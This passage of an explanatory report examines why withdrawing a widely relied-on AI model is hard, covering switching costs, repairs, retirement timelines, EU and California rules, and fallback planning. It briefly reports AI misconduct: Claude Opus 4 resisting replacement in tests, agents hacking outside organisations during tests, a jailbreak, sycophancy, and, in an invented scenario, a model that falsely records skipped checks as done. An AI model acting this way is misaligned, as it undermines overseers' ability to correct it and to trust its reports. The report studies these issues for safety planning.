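Kim's figures are more useful for judging how easily products could change provider. Only 3% of the moves involved software that already sent its requests through a layer designed to work with different models. Among the moves that named a new model, 8% went to another provider and 16% added a second provider alongside the first. About 70% stayed with the provider that had retired their model. The projects are open source and many are small, so a hospital or bank may be better prepared.

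Customers have plenty of suppliers to choose from. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, offers models from many companies, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists retired and retiring models from 15 developers. However, two suppliers may sell the same model. A company that buys Claude from both Anthropic and Amazon is protected if one of them has an outage, but not if Claude itself has a flaw.

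The alternatives also need enough computers to take over the work. Suppose one model handles 40% of all requests and three rivals handle 20% each. If the leading model stopped, the rivals would have to handle two-thirds more requests. Providers ration capacity even in ordinary times. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before, partly to preserve capacity for existing work.

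### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

Microsoft could fix the flaw behind WannaCry by correcting one calculation in Windows. A flaw that a model learned in training usually can't be fixed this way, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. A provider has four main ways to respond.

| Repair | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | A separate system can recognise the bad request or answer | Blocks some harmless requests and misses subtle errors |
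| Change the instructions | The model can behave correctly but often doesn't | Often reduces the problem without removing it |
| Retrain the model | The flaw affects many kinds of request | Takes longer and can change other behaviour |
| Return to an older version | The flaw is new and the old version is still available | Fails if the old version has the same flaw |

OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy by first changing the model's instructions and then restoring the previous version. Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5, but this flagged harmless requests more often. A filter would help much less if a model gave slightly worse loan assessments to one group of customers, because each answer could look reasonable on its own.

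Falling back on another model is safe only if that model lacks the same flaw. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, and rival developers train on much of the same public text. Anthropic found that other models could reproduce the most serious result of the Fable 5 jailbreak, so switching to one of them would not have removed that danger. A provider can test the fallback with the requests that exposed the flaw in the first model, though a rare flaw may take thousands of attempts to appear.

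Even a successful repair can break customers' products. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, warn that providers update hosted models without changing the version name, which can alter the format of answers or weaken safety limits that a product relied on. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends choosing, where possible, a version that stays the same, so that the customer controls when the model changes. This protects the customer's product, but if the provider leaves that version unchanged, as the customer wants, the flaw remains.

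### Copies that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model can't shut down other people's copies and may not be able to find them all, because anyone who holds a copy can rename it, compress it or train it further. AWS plans to remove more than 20 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, from its Bedrock service on March 30, 2027. Customers can still run the same models through another hosting company or on their own machines.

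If a dominant model with published weights turns out to be dangerous, its developer can release a corrected version, but everyone who holds a copy has to install it. The slow response to Microsoft's patch before WannaCry suggests that many would delay, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old copy. The developer could persuade responsible companies to stop using the model but could never fully withdraw it.

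### Why withdrawal might become impossible in practice

The provider of a hosted model can always switch it off, but may not dare to. If a model helps hospitals check prescriptions, switching it off could delay treatment the same day. The harm from leaving it on might be larger but spread over many patients, and doctors might never trace it to the model. People who lose a service also know whom to blame. GPT-4o's users had far less at stake than hospitals and banks would, and much less influence over the provider, but they still got the model's withdrawal delayed by six months. The Pentagon kept using Claude in a war even after declaring its maker a supply-chain risk.

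Even a hospital's good plan to switch to a rival model could fail if thousands of other organisations switched the same afternoon. Each organisation could test the fallback successfully without anyone testing whether all of them could use it at once.

The opposing argument is that AI models don't stay in use long enough to become as embedded as COBOL. Most have similar interfaces, so switching models often takes only small code changes, and customers can choose among several suppliers. The dates in the table, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and cover access through their own APIs, support the claim that providers replace models quickly.

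| Model | Release | Retirement | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | October 2026 | Under 5 months | None in Google's change log |
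| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 8 weeks | None in Google's change log |

On October 8, Google began automatically sending requests for the two Gemini models to newer versions instead of cutting customers off. This avoids an outage, but customers could be using a model they have not tested.

AI companies sometimes postpone a model's retirement. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026, as a customer noticed in *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*. Developers had asked for more time in *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, partly because the suggested replacements cost more, but it isn't clear that their request caused the delay.

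The same request gives June 17, 2026 as the original retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google Cloud later changed the listing to "not before October 16, 2026", and in September Google said it would keep the 2.5 models available "until further notice". For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that meant a few more months, because Google planned to redirect its requests to a newer model from December 1.

Cloud companies sometimes keep offering a model after its developer has retired it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on April 20, 2026, but AWS kept it available in most regions until September 10 and in Canada until November 27. AWS warns that a model's developer may raise its price during the last months. According to *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet doubled in that period to $6 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent and $30 per million received.

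The longest extensions went to customers who would find it hardest to switch models. In February 2026, Microsoft announced in a blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), that existing customers could run their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until March 31, 2027. It later moved the date to October 1, 2027, a year after the standard model's retirement. According to its government schedule, Microsoft also planned to keep GPT-4.1 for US government customers until October 2027, a year longer than for commercial customers. If a replacement reaches the government service late, Microsoft extends the old model so that customers have at least 30 days with both.

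All these extensions lasted a year or less, whereas some benefit offices have kept COBOL for 50 years. The extensions are good evidence that providers can keep retiring models on a fairly regular schedule, but weaker evidence that they could withdraw one in an emergency. Most of these models were old, newer ones were available, and nobody had said they were dangerous. None was a dominant model at the height of its use.

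Frequent retirement also gives customers practice mostly at moving to a newer model from the same provider, which is the easiest switch. If a flaw affected all of that provider's models, customers would need to move to a rival, and few of the projects in Kim's study had done so. Even an ordinary notice period leaves less time to practise than it appears to. Microsoft, for example, names a replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice could be out of date by the time customers move.

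A provider could therefore probably withdraw a hosted model from most users. It is more likely to leave the model running only for a few hospitals, banks or government offices that say they can't yet manage without it. Withdrawal would become harder if models stayed in service longer, because customers would have more time to build on them and less practice at switching to other models.

### A hypothetical flaw

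The following case and its numbers are invented. One model is the most widely used in hospitals, banks and software agents. Its provider discovers that, about once in 2,000 checks, the model skips the check but records it as done.

Hospitals use the model to check 400,000 prescriptions a day against patients' allergies and other medicines. It skips about 200 of these checks. If 1% of prescriptions contain a dangerous mistake, about two such mistakes go unnoticed each day. Banks use the same model to screen payments for fraud, and agents use it to confirm that new software has passed its tests before releasing the software.

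On the first day, the provider finds that a filter doesn't help, because a false report looks the same as a true one. It tries the previous version, but that skips checks almost as often. New instructions require the model to quote the records it compared, which cuts skipped checks by 80%. In hospitals, the expected number of missed mistakes falls from two a day to two every five days.

The provider could still switch the model off. Hospitals would then have to check 400,000 prescriptions by hand. At two minutes each, this would take about 1,700 pharmacists working eight-hour shifts. Hospitals couldn't find that many overnight, and delays could hurt more patients than the model's remaining errors. So the provider keeps the model on for hospitals and asks them to have a pharmacist check the most dangerous drugs. It blocks agents from releasing software without a person's approval, since most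 releases can wait. Banks hold large payments for review, so some customers can't pay for a house on time.

In the first week, banks that have tested a rival model switch to it by Wednesday. Others discover that the old model's name appears in dozens of their programs, or that the rival formats dates differently. So many customers switch that the rival's provider runs short of computers and limits new customers. It has to choose between serving a hospital that signed up on Thursday and a shopping company that signed up on Tuesday.

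Some companies don't know they are affected, because their software supplier uses the model without telling them. One small clinic finds out when its supplier switches models and answers stop appearing on the clinic's screens.

In the first month, the provider retrains the model and no longer finds the flaw in a million test checks. It offers the repaired version after three weeks. Agents move to it within days, but some hospitals have to repeat their safety tests first, and a few find that the new version raises so many false alarms that pharmacists start to ignore them.

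By the end of the month, 95% of requests go to the repaired version or a rival. The hospitals still using the flawed model ask for another 60 days. The provider can set a final date and risk stopping their work, or keep it running while their pharmacists continue to check the most dangerous prescriptions by hand.

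## Legal powers and plans for withdrawing a model

If hospitals asked to keep using a flawed model for another 60 days, the provider might not be free to decide alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine the provider for ignoring the request.

### What the EU can order

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission seek the withdrawal or recall of a model "where necessary and appropriate". In EU product law, withdrawing a product generally means stopping further supply, while recalling it also covers what customers already have. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, because the provider can cut off both new and existing users, but it matters a great deal for an open-weight model, because the developer can't take back copies that other people hold.

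The Commission also has milder powers, which it would normally use first. Under *Article 91*, it can request documents and information. It can also evaluate the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it may appoint independent experts to do so and demand access to the source code. The procedural rules it adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow this access to include the weights. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk. The provider can also offer remedies, which the Commission can make binding.

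Talks with the provider are optional, and the act requires an evaluation before the Commission can request safeguards, but not before it can request withdrawal. A recital reproduced by Springlex gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules, which normally allow at least ten working days to respond. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

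That would be too slow for a model that was harming patients every day. The July rules therefore allow urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission must first find that the provider appears to have broken the act. If a dangerous flaw appeared even though the provider had followed every rule, the Commission might have to rely instead on Article 93, whose wording does not require such a finding.

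Article 93 contains no notice period and no rule about customers who depend on the model. The words "necessary and appropriate" probably allow the Commission to consider the effect on a hospital that would lose its prescription checks, but no case has tested this.

The Commission does not appear to have used the power to withdraw a model. It could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026, and must wait until August 2027 to enforce them for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. It sent its first requests for information in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' AI agents hacked outside organisations during tests. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for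 information" and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Some lawyers doubt that the act covers those incidents, because the act exempts research. That doubt would matter much less for a model that hospitals and banks were already using.

### What developers must report

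Regulators need to know about a flaw before they can act on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the act. Signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within 60 days after that. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the two-day deadline covers incidents that affect critical infrastructure.

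Each report must describe the harm, the model's part in it and what the developer did in response. Signatories must also watch news reports, research and incident databases, and give customers a way to report problems. Customer reports could help with a subtle flaw, because one hospital may notice a skipped check, but only the provider can see that 50 hospitals have reported the same thing.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent threat, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The report must include little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, according to the text published by CounselStack.

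SB 53 doesn't give California the power to order a model's withdrawal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what would happen after a whistleblower's report, and warns that the public might never see the report. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The risk from a model that missed two dangerous prescriptions a day might never meet that definition, even if the total harm over several years was very large.

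### California's vetoed shutdown rule

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with withdrawal more directly. Before training a model covered by the bill, developers would have needed to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The duty would have applied only to copies under the developer's control. When shutting a model down, the developer would also have had to consider, as appropriate, whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

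The bill therefore acknowledged that a shutdown could do harm, but left the developer to weigh that harm against the danger of the model. It didn't require power companies or hospitals to prepare a fallback, so a developer could have complied with the bill and still been unwilling to shut the model down because of the harm that would follow.

Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His main objection, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, was that the bill applied without regard to whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments". The same objection applies to any shutdown rule based only on the model itself. Switching off a model that people use mostly for homework is much easier to justify than switching off an equally flawed one that checks prescriptions.

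### An early plan for emergencies

In September 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published one of the first detailed plans for withdrawing a dangerous model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argued in *Deployment corrections* that testing before release would miss some dangers, so developers needed a range of responses for models already in use. The table lists their five types of response and what each might mean for a hospital that relies on the model.

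| Response | Example | Likely effect on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban people who misuse the model, or admit only an approved list | None, if it is on the list |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Delays, unless it is exempt |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter out dangerous answers | Some tasks may fail |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications | It may lose the model completely |
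| Shut down | Remove the model from the market | It needs a fallback immediately |

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to combine these responses to avoid unnecessary harm. In one of their scenarios, a company finds that outsiders are using its model to destabilise a small country's government. The company limits how often people can use the model but exempts emergency services and energy companies. It lifts the limit several months later, after adding other protections.

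They also advised developers to agree on a fallback with each safety-critical customer in advance. The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and the contract would require the customer to maintain it. In an emergency, the developer would contact these customers first, then other businesses and finally individual subscribers. It would settle refund terms beforehand and exclude emergencies from any promise to keep the service running, so that it wouldn't be under contractual pressure to bring back a dangerous model.

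A contract may protect the developer from a lawsuit without protecting patients, because the customer may neglect the fallback or build a poor one. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that for some decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, limiting AI's role could be safer than relying on a fallback.

They were also concerned that developers might become less willing to withdraw models as more customers depended on them. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, but neither had time to become embedded. A developer that withdraws a model risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that companies could pool some of these losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The pool would need strict rules, since a company that expected others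 to share its losses might test its models less carefully.

### What developers have promised

Developers that sign the code of practice must add protections and reassess a model if they find its risks unacceptable, and must restrict or withdraw it if necessary. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, Anthropic said it would replace a model with a less capable one if it couldn't protect the original adequately.

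The signatories' promises are less detailed about what happens to customers. The code requires each company to write a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists what the framework must contain. The list includes levels of risk, the protections needed at each level and whether governments influence the company's decisions about releasing or using a model. It doesn't include a plan for customers who would lose a model they depended on.

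Ordinary retirement notices also fall short of what O'Brien and colleagues recommended. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. That is reasonable with 60 days' notice, but it would be a poor way to inform a hospital of an emergency withdrawal.

Cloud companies can keep offering a model after its developer has retired it, as Amazon did with Claude 3 Haiku. To withdraw a model in an emergency, Anthropic might need Amazon and Google to stop offering it too. O'Brien and colleagues recommended contracts that require any partner holding a model's weights to follow the developer's decision.

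### What preserving the weights allows

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its public models and of future models that it uses significantly inside the company. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons for this, including research, users' attachment to particular models and the speculative possibility that models have interests.

In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and behaved in worrying ways when it had no other way to avoid being replaced. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to resist retirement if it doesn't mean permanent deletion. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update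 on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Preserving models makes it less risky to withdraw one on weak evidence, because the company can restore it if the concern proves unfounded. The company can also return to an older version when a new one fails, and investigators can query the same model months after an accident.

However, customers can't count on getting a preserved model back, because Anthropic has promised to store its weights but hasn't promised to run it. A hospital that wanted an old model back would need Anthropic to find enough computers to run it, and probably to test it with current safeguards. The promise may also be worth little if the company fails. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, said the promise went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but that they still needed a practical way to offer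 access to old models.

A dangerous model can also be stolen from storage. O'Brien and colleagues listed destroying a model as a possible form of shutdown, but Anthropic's promise of preservation appears to rule this out for any model it has released. Preservation is the better choice for most flaws, since a model that skips prescription checks, for example, does no harm in storage. The case for destruction is stronger if the model could help someone build a biological weapon and the company doubts that it can keep the weights secure.

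### Exit plans at banks

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must cover the supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 28.8*. Banks would probably need one for a hosted model that screens payments for fraud.

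The bank must be able to leave a contract without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or reducing the quality of its service. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) explains that the bank needs a separate exit plan for each such contract. The template includes a test log and step-by-step instructions for the switch.

An exit plan can meet the rules on paper and still fail. In RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, the compliance company Copla warns that many banks think a right to end the contract is all their exit plan needs. A bank could have that right and still have fraud checks that work with only one model. Copla has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in banks' plans, but TSB's failed IT migration showed how much can go wrong even when a bank chooses the date.

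DORA is a useful example for hospitals and public agencies, but it has two weaknesses in an emergency. A bank might plan for a six-month exit but have only six hours to complete it. Also, because each bank makes its own plan, the plans don't show whether a popular fallback has enough capacity for every bank that has chosen it.

### What a second supplier would cost

In this example, which uses invented figures, a hospital group would lose $200,000 a day without its AI model. Switching to a rival would take 20 days without preparation, or two days with a tested replacement. Keeping the replacement ready takes two engineers, who cost $300,000 a year in total. Their work would save $3.6 million in an emergency withdrawal, so it is worth paying for if the chance of one is above about 8% a year.

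A clinic that would lose $5,000 a day would save only $90,000, so it would never hire the engineers. If 100 clinics shared the cost through their software supplier, each would pay $3,000 a year, and preparation would be worthwhile at a yearly risk of about 3%. So small customers will probably depend on their software suppliers to prepare for them. These calculations leave out harm to patients that the hospital or clinic doesn't pay for, so both may prepare too little.

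Buying from several suppliers, as the Pentagon now does, helps only if each office has tested its work with more than one model and the other suppliers have spare computers. Nobody is likely to pay for enough idle machines to replace a model that handles 40% of all requests. But if hospitals, banks and emergency services sent 5% of that model's requests, moving only those customers would increase the other suppliers' work by about 3%.

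That much spare capacity seems affordable. But the rivals would have to know in advance which customers to admit first, and turn away others who might pay more. They are unlikely to do this unless contracts reserve the capacity or a regulator requires it.

### Rehearsals

Rehearsing a model's withdrawal can reveal problems that a written plan misses. A hospital could send its prescription checks to a rival model for an hour on a quiet morning, with extra pharmacists on duty. It might find that one program still calls the old model, or that the rival's answers don't appear on the ward's screens. A provider could also hold a brief trial shutdown before a planned retirement, as Adobe might have done with Flash.

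During a rehearsal, the rival model may miss a dangerous prescription, and staff have to leave other work to supervise it. The results also go out of date quickly. If the main model and the fallback are each replaced about once a year, the hospital has to repeat its tests about twice a year to be confident that the switch still works.

A joint exercise could test whether many hospitals can switch at once, perhaps by having every hospital in one region switch on the same morning. It would be harder to organise than a test at one hospital and would put more patients at risk if it failed, so the organisers might begin with copies of old requests, which don't affect anyone's treatment.

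### Withdrawing a model in stages

A staged withdrawal ends access for most users first and gives critical customers more time. It works best when the danger comes from misuse. For example, if criminals are using a model to write malicious software, the provider can cut off the public while hospitals keep using it fairly safely.

In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company considers keeping its model available only to approved customers but decides to remove it completely, because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

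Withdrawing a model in stages works less well when the model makes dangerous mistakes, because the customers who keep it longest are the ones where its mistakes can do the most harm. If a model skips one check in 2,000, that may be only a nuisance to a shopping company, which can stop using it the same day, but a patient could die at a hospital that needs another 60 days. Giving the hospital extra time makes sense only if its staff can catch enough of the errors in the meantime.

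The last customers to leave may also keep asking for more time. The provider could raise the price every month, as Microsoft did every year for businesses on Windows 10, but a hospital that can't move would have to pay or go without. The provider may spend less by helping hospitals move. If running the flawed model for the last 40 hospitals costs $2 million a month, the provider could spend $50,000 on engineers for each hospital and break even by switching the model off one month sooner.
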